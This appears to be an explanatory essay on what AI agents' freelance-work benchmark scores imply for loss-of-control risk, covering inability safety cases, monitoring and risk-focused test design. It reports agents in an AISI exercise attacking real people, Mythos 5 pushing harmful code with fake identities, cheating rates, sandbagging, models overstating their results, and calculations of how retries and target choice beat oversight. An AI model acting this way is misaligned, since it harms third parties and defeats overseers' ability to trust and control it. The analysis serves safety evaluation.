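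A café in Stockholm, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini, made $5,700 in sales in roughly its first month and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the agent arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. But it also bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves, and on some days it forgot to order bread. Andon Labs suspects that earlier orders had dropped out of the agent's context window.

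The café's losses are weak evidence about the agent's ability, because most new cafés spend more than they earn in their first month as they buy equipment and find customers. A profit would also be hard to interpret, because the baristas make the coffee and can correct bad decisions, the sponsor can cover wages, and some visitors come because an AI is in charge. To measure the agent's contribution, Andon Labs would have to open a similar café with a human manager and the same budget.

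### Agents in business for themselves

There is little reliable evidence of agents taking freelance work independently. Some freelancers submit work that AI has done for them, but a person still finds the client, can check the files and is responsible for mistakes, so the freelancer's income is a poor measure of what the agent could earn alone.

The closest thing to a proper test is Andon Labs' new *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents think up their own businesses and try to make a profit with real money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer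 couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have done better. Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, Translated by Tomorrow made one and lost $104, and Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, at $89 per business. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

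The test was hard for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the work. Three days is very short for a business with no reputation. The rules also banned cold outreach (contacting strangers to offer a service), which protects the public but removes one of the usual ways a new freelancer finds a first client. None of the agents had past reviews, which marketplace clients use to choose between bidders.

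Luck also matters a great deal with so few sales. If each of Astra's five businesses averaged one sale a week, there would still be about a 10 percent chance that none of them sold anything in 77 hours.

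## What do these scores say about the risk of losing control of AI?

Tests of paid work interest people who study loss of control because an AI that had escaped its operators' control would have to support itself. It would need to pay for or steal the computers it ran on, and to keep going for weeks, through many kinds of work, with nobody to fix its mistakes. It would also start without the money, bank account and debit card that the agents running businesses for Andon Labs had. An agent that can't turn a complete brief into acceptable files, with good software and a day to do it, would probably also struggle to support itself while people tried to shut it down.

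The scores are most relevant to whether an AI could earn money. Given its acceptance rate on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 could probably pay for its own computing. But it would have to find clients, pass a marketplace's identity checks and get paid, and the index tests none of that. An AI could also get money by fraud, and its success with logos and floor plans is weak evidence of how good it would be at that.

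### Low scores as a safety argument

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the term "safety case" for a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In 2024 AISI published a template for one kind, the inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm in question.

OpenAI has used SWE-Lancer as evidence for such arguments. The *GPT-4.5 System Card* of February 2025 included it among the tests of "model autonomy", which OpenAI tracked because an AI would need autonomy to copy itself to other computers, improve itself or gather resources. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5's autonomy risk as low. By April, OpenAI had revised its policy, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* used SWE-Lancer as evidence about AI self-improvement. A model would be rated "High" if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much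 as a very good mid-career research engineer would. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached this threshold, and in August it concluded the same about GPT-5.

SWE-Lancer was one of several tests in these assessments, which also covered reproducing research papers and code changes made by OpenAI's engineers. It is a fairly indirect measure of AI research ability, since most of its tasks involve fixing or extending an ordinary app. OpenAI also didn't name a dollar total at which a model would count as a research engineer, so the scores could be only part of the evidence for that judgement.

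Once models start to pass a test like this, as they did on most of SWE-Lancer's coding tasks, it can no longer support the argument that they are safe because they lack dangerous abilities. Anthropic's own tests have a similar problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report on ai.rud.is, the company still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now score near the maximum on its best task-based tests.

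Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats capability as one part of an argument about misalignment, meaning that a model has aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if the company were wrong. Its overall rating for this risk nevertheless rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

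Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If METR is right, confidence that the risk is low depends largely on whether outsiders can tell how limited the models are.

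### Paid work and dangerous work

To argue from a low Remote Labor Index score that an AI could not cause serious harm, one must assume that causing such harm requires the abilities the index tests, and that a model with those abilities would get a high score.

GPT-5.5's results give good reason to doubt the first assumption. In spring 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from beginning to end. The same model failed 15 out of 16 freelance jobs.

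The two results are easier to reconcile if agents fail at paid projects mostly because they can't see or hear what is wrong with their work. An intruder finds out at once whether a password works, but a model that has drawn a clumsy engagement ring gets no such feedback. Low scores on work that is hard to check are therefore weak evidence about how well agents would do dangerous work that is easy to check, as breaking into computers often is.

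An AI trying to avoid human control might have to run servers, persuade people to help it, coordinate with copies of itself and keep working for months. The index also covers almost none of this, because Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, client contact, teamwork and open-ended contracts. Agents are probably better at running servers than at animation, but they may be much worse at some of the other tasks.

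The second assumption can fail because of the limits evaluators set. AISI found that raising the cap on agents' computing use changes both their measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. An agent that stole computing power would not have to stop at $50, although one that had to pay for it out of its earnings might have to stop much sooner.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has tested ten methods of detecting it. Sandbagging probably doesn't explain the scores on freelance projects, because the failures match weaknesses that models show elsewhere, such as poor control of 3D software. It would be a more serious concern if a model could tell that a test measured dangerous abilities.

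### Fifty tries at 5 percent

A score of 5 percent describes one attempt at each project on a list that somebody else drew up. An agent with its own aims could try again, and it could choose what to try. If each attempt had a separate 5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

1 − 0.95^50 = 92 percent

The calculation is correct only if attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. When a model fails because it can't operate a program or lacks a piece of knowledge, it will probably fail the same way next time. An average success rate of 5 percent might mean that the agent has a 50 percent chance per try on one target in ten and no chance on the other nine. Fifty tries at a single randomly chosen target would then have only about a 10 percent chance of producing a success, because nine targets in ten are impossible.

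An agent that hands in an empty folder on a benchmark moves on to the next project, but in a real attempt to cause harm, someone may notice the failure and stop the agent. The table uses invented figures to show how much these differences matter, all starting from an average success rate of 5 percent.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try has a separate 5% chance | 92% |
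| One target in ten is easy (50% per try) and the rest are impossible, and all 50 tries go to one target | 10% |
| The same mix of targets, with one try at each of 50 | 92% |
| Separate 5% chances, but each failure has a 10% chance of getting the agent caught and stopped | 34% |
| Separate 5% chances, but each failure has a 50% chance of getting the agent caught and stopped | 10% |

Spreading the attempts over many targets brings the chance of success back up to 92 percent, so an agent that can reach many targets is much more worrying than one that can only keep attacking the same one. Good monitoring lowers the chance more than a modest drop in ability would. If the success rate per try fell from 5 percent to 4 and nobody was watching, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries would still be 87 percent.

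Choosing the right tasks can help an agent even more than making repeated attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds 32 percent of the time on a tenth of all tasks and 2 percent of the time on the rest, an average of 5 percent. It needs 45 tries for a 90 percent chance of at least one success if it picks tasks at random, but only six if it sticks to the tasks it is good at.

To do that, the agent has to identify what it is good at, but the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own work. An agent that can't tell a good result from a bad one also can't tell when to stop trying. Both problems are smaller where success is obvious, as in much of hacking.

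One attempt can also make later attempts more likely to succeed. In an AISI test in July 2026, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, along with accounts and files for them to reuse. Agents in later runs found and used them.

### Harm below a client's standard

A cybersecurity exercise run by AISI is the clearest evidence that an agent can be dangerous without doing work a client would accept. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse, to find out the most they could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

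In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them had depended on people being alert.

A test that counts accepted deliverables would give Mythos 5 a zero for this attempt, because the maintainer rejected its code. Yet the attempt used up a volunteer's time, and a less careful maintainer might have approved the code, which could then have reached everyone who used the software. Some of the agent's other actions, such as sending people deceptive messages, didn't need anyone's approval. Such messages can do damage even if they fool only one person in a thousand, a success rate far too low for a freelancer to stay in business.

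The incident also shows that a client's standards can protect people. The harmful code could only work if a human reviewer accepted it, and the reviewer rejected it, as maintainers do with many patches from AI. Better work would have been harder to stop, so some kinds of harm become more likely as scores on paid work rise, especially harms that require an AI to get its work past a careful person.

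Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, about 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. These rates apply only to unusual conditions. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task's intended limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. But AISI says faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended.

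### How long a low score lasts

Anthropic's report covers its models up to 15 July 2026. Between July and November, the best score on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled. A safety argument based on what models can't do therefore goes out of date quickly, and the developer has to make it again for each new model. Anthropic says one limit of its assessment is that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

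Progress from better tools is a bigger problem for an inability argument than progress from better models, because anyone can give an existing model better tools after its developer has finished the safety assessment. The model's risk can then rise even though the model hasn't changed.

### High scores and set briefs

A high score is also weak evidence of high risk. An agent could complete all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index without choosing its own goals or ignoring an instruction. The score measures what an agent can do for a client, but loss of control also depends on how the agent tends to behave.

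Even tests that specialists design to assess safety often leave out propensity. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 on five tasks before Anthropic released it. In its summary, METR focuses on how far the model could speed up AI research and does not assess whether the model is aligned.

An invented example shows why both parts matter. Agent A succeeds at 41 percent of what it attempts and breaks the rules in 0.8 percent of its tasks. Agent B succeeds at 6 percent and breaks the rules in 20 percent. If these rates also apply to harmful actions, A succeeds at a harmful action in about 0.3 percent of tasks and B in 1.2 percent, so the weaker agent does harm nearly four times as often.

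Multiplying the two rates assumes that ability doesn't affect how often an agent breaks the rules, but it might. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking limits. If so, a more capable agent would have less reason to cheat on a given task, because it could do the work properly, but its users would probably give it harder tasks.

#### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI systems, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026. The tracker shows how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

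| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Fable 5.2, which has the best published score on the Remote Labor Index, cheated about a fifteenth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model can therefore be good at paid work without cheating often. Knowing whether ability and cheating are related would require scores on both tests for many more models.

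Cheating is also a limited proxy for loss of control, because an agent that cheats is usually still trying to do what its user asked, though by means the user would not accept. But the agents in the AISI incident, too, began by trying to solve the exercise they had been set, so how an agent treats limits that block its goal is relevant evidence. Even at the lowest rate in the table, 0.8 percent of runs, an agent would cheat about eight times in every thousand tasks, which adds up when people use agents at scale.

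AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. It found cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations, although the models weren't prompted to cheat. AISI uses an AI model to read the records of each run. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

A model can also look safer than its predecessors in one test and less safe in another. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, AISI reported that in its own simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, since ordinary coding and a hacking exercise give a model different reasons to break the rules.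 A single cheating rate therefore can't show how likely a model is to misbehave in general, and a single automation rate has the same limitation as a measure of ability.

#### Whether the model thinks the situation is real

Researchers at AISI reran the July exercise in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

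In its October summary of that work, AISI (2026) reports that the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often but mentioned more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

Tests of paid work have a milder version of this problem. Fable 5.2, for example, recognised that the vending-machine business was a simulation. A model has less reason to behave differently when it is tested on a freelance brief, because the right thing to do is the same whether or not the client is real.

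#### How high scores could raise the risk indirectly

People give agents that do good work more tasks and more access, and check their work less. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as developers' output doubled. Rising scores on paid work could therefore increase the risk even if models were no more likely to misbehave, because an agent that did misbehave would have more access and less human oversight. Companies could also reduce the risk by using some of the money they save on routine work to improve monitoring. The scores alone can't show which of these will happen.

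### Whole projects in AI research

Safety researchers worry more about the automation of AI research than of any other kind of paid work. If AI systems could do AI research unaided, they could help build their successors, and progress might become too fast for people to check each new system properly. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes automating this research as the goal of the leading AI companies.

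The study behind that article, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by Kirgis and colleagues, is the closest equivalent to the Remote Labor Index. The researchers gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, and agents with a true acceptance rate of 50 percent would fail both a quarter of the time.

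*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) scores models on a scale instead of as a simple pass or fail. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups, which would be a serious fault in a research assistant, because supervisors often rely on the write-up instead of repeating the experiments.

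Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the problem, and their training data already included the human method. A test of invention like this one stops working once the invention is in the models' training data. The Remote Labor Index can reuse its private projects for much longer because nobody publishes the answers.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It is compatible with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI found, though it seems to conflict with them, because it measures the share of work done and not the rate at which whole projects succeed. A research team can delegate a quarter of its work,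 mostly tasks with clear results, and still choose every research question itself.

People also disagree about what the figure means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the critic Nathan Calvin listed it among reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was ordinary business.

For risks from automated R&D, the agents' autonomy may matter less than how fast people and AI work together. Researchers who check and redo an agent's work could still progress much faster than before, just as GDPval's experts save time with drafts that are often wrong. Tests that count only finished, unaided projects would miss that acceleration, so METR studies it directly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low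 risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check much of the evidence for that conclusion. METR had extensive access to non-public data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but to avoid helping other AI developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Freelance projects are a much cruder measure, but ten of those in the Remote Labor Index are public, so anyone can open the files and judge them.

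### What a measure built for risk would need

A test of outcomes designed to measure risk would choose its tasks based on how harm could happen, not on what clients buy. For AI research, Epoch AI has made a start by listing more than sixty tasks in six categories, modelled on the O*NET database that OpenAI used to choose GDPval's occupations. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. These ratings are judgements, but evaluators could use the list to sample real projects and count how many an agent completes. For escape, AISI already has RepliBench, which tests abilities an AI would need to copy itself, and SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments they run in.

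The scoring would also have to change. An average over all tasks suits a client with varied work, but a risk assessor needs to know which tasks an agent can do reliably, because an agent with its own aims would concentrate on those. Evaluators would have to allow several attempts at each task and record how the chance of success grew. They would also have to measure how often monitoring caught the failures, because in the invented examples this had as large an effect as the choice of targets.

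The test would also have to record how the agent behaved. On the Remote Labor Index, an honest failure and a faked result, such as GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, both get the lowest rating. They may be equally useless to a client, but they mean very different things for safety. To assess risk, an evaluator would want to know whether the agent admitted that the 3D model was unfinished and whether it stayed within its limits.

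Serious misbehaviour may be rare, and ruling out rare events takes many runs. To be 95 percent confident that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a single case. Evaluators spent 11.4 minutes on each freelance project, and at that rate one person would need 570 hours to check 3,000 runs. Checking how an agent behaved at every step would take longer than judging the files it produced, so automated monitors, which miss some cases, would do much of the checking.

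An agent could do more damage during a more realistic test. AISI gave its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and real people became targets as a result. It is now restricting that access further, adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen, and checking that each task can be solved in the intended way. These changes make the tests safer, but a model may more easily recognise a restricted environment as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests it believed the situation was simulated.
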